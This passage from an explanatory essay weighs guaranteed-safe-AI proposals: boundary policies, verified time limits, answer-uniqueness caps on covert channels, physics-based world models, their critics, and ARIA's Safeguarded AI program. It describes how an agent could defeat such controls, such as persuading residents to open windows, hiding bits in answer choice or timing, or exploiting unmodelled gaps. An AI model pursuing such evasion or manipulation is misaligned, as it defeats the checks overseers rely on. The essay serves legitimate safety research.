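The policy can refer only to actions, events and recorded states, so it can't require the agent to be truthful or to avoid manipulating people. If a household robot may send email, the policy can limit who receives its messages. But if the robot emails a resident and persuades them to open the windows, the framework will record only a permitted email. A boundary guarantee can therefore protect the proof about the temperature only if the designers can express every way the robot could cause the house to cool as a condition on its actions.

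The guarantee is also weaker when the interface is broader. If the agent is allowed to run any command on a computer, the proof establishes little about what the agent can do with those commands. The policy may also be incomplete. In one variant of Moon and Varshney's system, the AI that wrote the specification never filled in a field that the safety condition referred to. This made the condition trivially true, and the proof still passed all three of the system's quality checks.

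### Limits on time and choice

Developers can also verify an agent for only a short period of operation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that when the period ends, the agent should shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. At the earlier error rate of 0.001 per step, shortening the period from 1,000 steps to 100 raises confidence in a proof from 37% to about 90%. But over ten periods of 100 steps, confidence falls back to 37% unless something improves between them. Measuring the state of the world again can help, because it gives errors in the model's predictions less time to build up.

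Limiting how long an agent acts doesn't limit how long its effects last. A robot that removed a house's loft insulation in July could still pass a one-day proof about the temperature, but the house would get cold in December.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposes limiting the agent's choice of answers instead. The agent would have to prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. It could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. For example, if the question is "What are the prime factors of 35, in increasing order?", an agent can't hide a message in "5, 7". If 1,024 answers were acceptable, its choice among them could convey up to 10 bits. Ammann suggests that developers could cap this information when requiring a unique answer is impractical.

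The limit of one bit applies to each question, so a thousand questions could allow a thousand bits. It also assumes that the agent has no other way to send information. An agent that could choose which second of an hour to answer in could convey almost 12 more bits. A fixed delay would prevent this. The proposal also rules out tasks such as writing a program or a letter, because they have many correct answers.

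### Whether the regress ends

Each restriction is itself a shield that relies on assumptions. The filter depends on an accurate map, the quantilizer on a safe base distribution, and the framework on there being no way to bypass it. If keeping those assumptions true always takes another restriction, a skeptic could argue that developers have gained nothing.

As with hardware verification, restricting the agent still helps if the new assumptions are easier to check or harder to break. Moon and Varshney say their deployed system still relies on the policy, the definitions that connect the model to real events, effect exclusivity, the proof checker and compiler, and a small piece of code that passes actions to the framework. Their list does not include the AI's training or aims. People can inspect most of the listed items before the agent starts, but they cannot check in advance everything it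 might do.

Effect exclusivity is harder to check because it is another open-ended condition. It replaces the assumption that nothing interferes with the assumption that nothing gets around the boundary. This is still an improvement, because engineers build the boundary and can remove network connections and accounts that the agent doesn't need. Moon and Varshney argue that the match between their specification and the running software does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. An agent's capability doesn't affect whether a gap exists, but a more capable agent is more likely to find one.

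A new restriction can also rest on worse assumptions than the one it replaces. For example, if designers trust a learned imitator in place of the people it imitates, the agent can exploit the imitator's uncertainty. The regress objection is therefore a good reason to compare the assumptions before and after adding a restriction, but it doesn't show that restrictions are useless.

### The cost in usefulness

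A decision module that rejected every new command would satisfy Mehmood and colleagues' safety theorem. They therefore also prove that the main controller keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a safe sequence of commands available and the other two components are optimal. Real components will sometimes block a safe command because they can't find such a sequence or can't check it in time.

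Agents that ask for help need people available to answer. Cohen and colleagues also accept that keeping an agent close to human behavior could limit how far it surpasses people. They hope for an agent that is somewhat better than humans and avoids catastrophe, but they don't offer a way to reach the best possible performance.

Sometimes staying within the model's domain is the wrong choice. A filter that keeps the house's heat loss below 0.1 kilowatts per degree will stop the robot from opening a window when the kitchen fills with smoke. The designers could add an exception for smoke, but the proof about the temperature would no longer cover days when the exception is used. They could also let a resident override the filter, but this works only if someone is home.

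## The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

A filter that limits a robot to actions covered by a narrow model may block useful or even necessary ones, so it matters a lot how good the model can be. Dalrymple and colleagues think that people, with help from AI, can build models good enough to support guarantees about highly capable agents. Critics think this will work for software and a few other well-understood systems, but not for an agent that deals with people and the wider world.

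### Physical law as a floor

David Dalrymple wants to base specifications on physics because a few years of powerful AI may change almost everything else, including roads, markets and people's habits. Dalrymple expects physical phenomena to stay the same whatever AI agents do, and thinks scientific explanations of them are compact enough for people to understand.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if developers managed to build them:

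| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data and the system's design contain hidden assumptions about the world |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | Causal models generated by machine learning, which people test against models written by scientists |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully checked |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
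| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

The learned model of the fireball game would be at level 1, while an engineer's model of a house's heat loss could reach level 3 after a careful review. A level 5 proof could show that a program never outputs a number above 100, but not that a heater keeps a house warm, because heaters don't work in every possible world. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

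The idea of a floor matters most at level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics is unfinished but think current theories are completely accurate in some domains. Quantum gravity, for example, seems to make no difference to today's AI systems. The main obstacle is the enormous amount of computation required, which they hope to reduce by building models in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such abstractions as still "challenging to construct".

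Physical limits are also often too loose to be useful. The energy in a robot's 1 kilowatt-hour battery can't warm a tonne of water by even one degree, whatever the robot invents, but the robot may be able to switch on a water heater that draws power from elsewhere.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building tighter limits into machines. Chips would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification, and drones, robots and DNA synthesizers would check for compliance before acting. Even a very intelligent AI can't prove a false theorem, so an untrusted AI could write the proofs and a simple program could check them. A terrorist group trying to spread a virus with an AI's help would then face separate checks in the design software, the chips, the synthesizer and the drones. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biological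 laboratories first, then the chips that run advanced AI.

They compare such a chip's guarantee to a law of physics, because the chip could no more run a forbidden program than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. This is a fair description while the chip is intact and behaves as its designers' model predicts, but Rowhammer showed that a program can sometimes change that behavior. The guarantee is therefore less like the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion machines everywhere, than like Hooke's law, which holds for a particular spring only until it is stretched too far.

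Philosophers disagree about whether even the laws of physics are hedged. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, argue that the fundamental ones are not. Newton's second law is about the total force on a body, so an unexpected magnetic force doesn't make it false. Someone who predicts a planet's path from gravity alone must assume that there is no such force, but this assumption is a condition for applying the law, not a hedge in the law itself. Cartwright holds that all laws are hedged, because nothing guarantees that a theory will work outside the situations it was built for. In *Reply*, however, Cartwright admits to occasionally overstating the case and considers the question open. A safety proof needs conditions of application either way, because it predicts what will happen in a particular place. Earman and Roberts also doubt that exceptionless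 laws exist outside fundamental physics, and most practical models rely on laws from outside it.

Andrew Dickson, who wrote a detailed critique of both proposals, objects that knowing the laws is not enough. He argues that scientists would have to simulate about 36 trillion cells for years to predict what a new virus would do to someone. In 2022, a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Scientists would also need to know the body's initial state. A map of about a millionth of a human brain, made by scientists at Google, took up 1.4 petabytes. A map of a whole brain at the same level of detail would take up about a million times as much, and would describe one person at one moment.

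Even a perfect simulation would only predict where the atoms go, so somebody would still have to define which outcomes count as harm. Dickson points out that the builders of a world model for a chatbot wouldn't know whose minds to include, and might not be able to define misinformation. Even a genuine photograph, for example, can mislead people if someone posts it out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague and hard to formalize.

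Dickson illustrates what verification achieves today with the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that certain internal faults would not make the software fail, but not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

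Omohundro replies that a biosafety board could approve a list of DNA sequences, so the proof would only have to show that the synthesizer makes nothing else, not that the listed sequences are harmless. This is a good answer for DNA, because a computer can compare a sequence with a list, though the board still has to judge what is harmful and the machine still has to resist tampering. The same method would not work for a chatbot, because no board could approve every useful sentence in advance.

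### Vague models and human psychology

Nora Ammann answers objections like Dickson's by arguing that a model has to be true but doesn't have to be exact. Predicting how often a patient will cough might require an impossible simulation. But Ammann argues that researchers could show that a virus can't infect people at all by checking every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells and confirming that none would let the virus in. With 10 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, for example, that would take 50,000 small simulations instead of one enormous one.

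Like other sound overapproximations, this test would reject some safe things, including some useful gene therapies. It also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson mentions that someone could insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which the test would not detect. Still, the example shows that answering a question about safety can be much easier than making a full prediction.

Ammann's other example is weaker. Google DeepMind trained a table tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. Ammann says this was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but also notes that the simulation had no certified limit on its errors. The example therefore shows only that a rough model can be useful, not that anyone can prove such a model sound.

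Hatfield-Dodds thinks a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, and calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be both feasible and informative. Another critic asked Ammann how anyone would produce such an overapproximation for human psychology, or write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting people's psychology.

For physical tasks, engineers can sometimes rely on limits of the human body instead of modeling psychology. Nobody can run at 13 meters per second, so a pedestrian 30 meters from a car's path can't reach it on foot within two seconds, whatever anyone has told them.

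Such a limit doesn't help when the danger is that someone will open a window. A model that lets residents do anything physically possible is too vague for a proof, and one that assumes they never open windows on freezing days fails once a persuasive robot gives them a reason to. A useful model would have to fall between these two, and building it would require knowing the limits of what an agent could persuade residents to do, when that agent may be more persuasive than any human.

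In an early version of the plan, Dalrymple proposed, as a safeguard, using a model that doesn't predict how people will respond. Without a prediction of how a resident will respond to an email, the robot can't prove that sending one will get the window opened, so it has to find a plan that doesn't depend on persuasion. This should discourage deliberate manipulation. But a plan can also influence people as a side effect, and the verifier would then have to show that every possible response is safe. Dalrymple accepted that someone could replace the vague model with a detailed one of how people react to language, and classed this as misuse. Dalrymple gave the whole plan about a 30% chance of working in time.

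Ammann accepts that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do, unless their differences average out. Differences in household electricity use, for example, can average out. Suppose each of a million households uses 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt. If they act independently, their total demand averages a million kilowatts, with a standard deviation of only 1,000 kilowatts, or 0.1%. But an agent that could message every household might persuade a tenth of them to turn on a 2-kilowatt heater at the same moment. Demand would rise by 200,000 kilowatts, or 200 standard deviations.

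As with the duplicate temperature sensors, independence is a shielding condition. An agent that only turns power stations on and off may have no way to break that independence, but an agent that also sets the price of electricity has one. Whether Ammann's examples, such as running grids and supply chains, are suitable problems therefore depends on what else the agent is allowed to control.

### The ceiling on capability

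Ammann also limits the approach to AI systems that are capable enough to greatly help people who want to cause large-scale harm, but that cannot "discover and exploit new physical principles in silico" (by computation alone).

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant the next time physics is revised. Most revisions would do no harm. Newton's laws, for example, are still accurate enough for building bridges. The danger comes from an agent that discovers where current theories fail and can bring about those conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues would require the system to stay within the conditions where the theories are accurate, but they can't specify the limits of those conditions if only the agent knows them.

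It is unclear how anyone could verify that an agent is below the ceiling. Developers could ask it to find new physics and see whether it fails, but Dalrymple and colleagues themselves argue that tests can't rule out a danger. They point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for a British research program, also argues that an evaluation that finds no problem gives very little confidence that none exists. If tests are the only evidence that an agent is below the ceiling, the guarantee has the same weakness as the methods it was supposed to improve on.

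Developers can get somewhat better evidence by limiting what the agent can use. An agent without access to a laboratory can't run an experiment to confirm a new principle, but it might find one in data that physicists have already published.

The results of 2026 show that AI can find things that experts have missed, but not that any AI has reached Ammann's ceiling. The attack on HAWK and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December were mathematical discoveries, and a computer can check many of those without an experiment. But an agent doesn't need new physics to break most models. Rowhammer and Thompson's circuit both used effects that were consistent with known physics but absent from the designers' models. An agent well below the ceiling could therefore still break a guarantee based on a wiring diagram or a model of office routines.

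Forecasts are not a reliable substitute for tests either. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected.

### Assumptions that people can read

Ammann's more general defense, which Dalrymple and colleagues also give, is that the assumptions in a world model are at least explicit. Ammann adds that guarantees don't obviously need more assumptions than other methods, or more doubtful ones. For example, developers who rely on training assume that an agent's good behavior in tests will continue elsewhere, and may be unable to say what that depends on.

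But experts can't write detailed models of everything by hand, so Ammann wants AI to help them, with people checking the result. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models write formal models. They gave five language models descriptions of nine simple games and asked for a formal model of each game, listing its players, states, possible actions and probabilities. Each language model tried every game three times, producing 135 formal models.

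A mechanical audit checked, among other things, that each formal model ran and that its probabilities added up to 1. Of the 135 models, 134 passed, but only 28 of those exactly matched a reference model the researchers had written. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average score was 0.37. All 135 models passed an automated checklist of what each should include and avoid, so the checklist didn't detect the differences either.

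In the games, the language models mostly added things that weren't in the rules. The rules of one game allowed two levels of bid and explicitly ruled out inventing more, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a version with four levels and 101 states. An extra move for an opponent makes a proof more cautious, because the proof has to cover that move too, but an extra move for the system itself is dangerous, since a planner could rely on a bid that the real game doesn't allow.

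The errors were different in more open-ended situations, such as deciding how to share scarce resources, where four of the five language models mostly left out things the researchers expected. Omissions are worse for a guarantee because a proof can't cover a person or an outcome missing from the model it is based on.

These figures probably overstate the number of bad models. The comparison penalized harmless differences, such as splitting one state into two. When the results from all five language models differed from the reference on the same game, the game's description may have allowed several reasonable versions. But the comparison covered only the first three moves, so it could have missed later errors. Djaffal and colleagues did not measure whether the differences led to worse plans.

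The study supports part of Ammann's defense. The extra bids were written down, so anyone who compared the model with the rules could find them, while an error inside a neural network would be much harder to find. But someone has to make the comparison, and the automated checks didn't. No experts corrected these models, so the study doesn't show how well Ammann's full process would work. Checking 101 states by hand is tedious but possible, but a model of a national power grid would be far too large to check that way. Testing a model's predictions would help, although predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, according to *Towards Safe World Models*.

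### How ARIA changed its program

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put these ideas into practice through its Safeguarded AI program. The program's budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. Dalrymple was its first director, followed by Ammann.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for the program proposed a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI agent act only within verified limits. One part of the program would build tools for writing models and checking proofs, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results to problems such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understood and in which small errors about the starting conditions wouldn't ruin the predictions. Choosing these easier cases would avoid some of Dickson's objections.

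The larger hope was that countries and companies might agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers if researchers could show that gatekeepers would make advanced AI safe in less than 15 years and provide more than 5% of its potential economic value in the meantime.

In November 2025, ARIA stopped choosing a team for the part of the program that would train AI. Dalrymple said in the ARIA interview that they would probably have rejected every applicant, because ordinary AI progress was likely to produce many of the required abilities soon. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools. It later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA explains on its web page that AI had advanced faster than it projected, "falsifying the hypothesis" that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

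In *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the changes: AI is progressing quickly, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. As an example of this speed, Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The program now aims to help AI agents produce verified software, hardware and scientific models to make society harder to attack. Power grids, transport and medical devices remain later targets.

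Neither reason is that verification failed, and ARIA says it still believes in the program's vision. But the first applications are now in software, where proofs already work well and critics have the fewest doubts. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be great, but says it isn't really an AI safety agenda. Ammann replies that secure infrastructure would limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do. That is a good reason to fund the work, but limiting damage is a different benefit from guaranteeing what a capable agent will do.

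The new plan also relies more on AI that other companies have trained. Ammann says nobody needs to trust the AI agents blindly, but accepts that how much they can help depends on their alignment and reliability. The thesis therefore leaves open whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". In its 2026 funding call, ARIA invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to test those components by attacking them.
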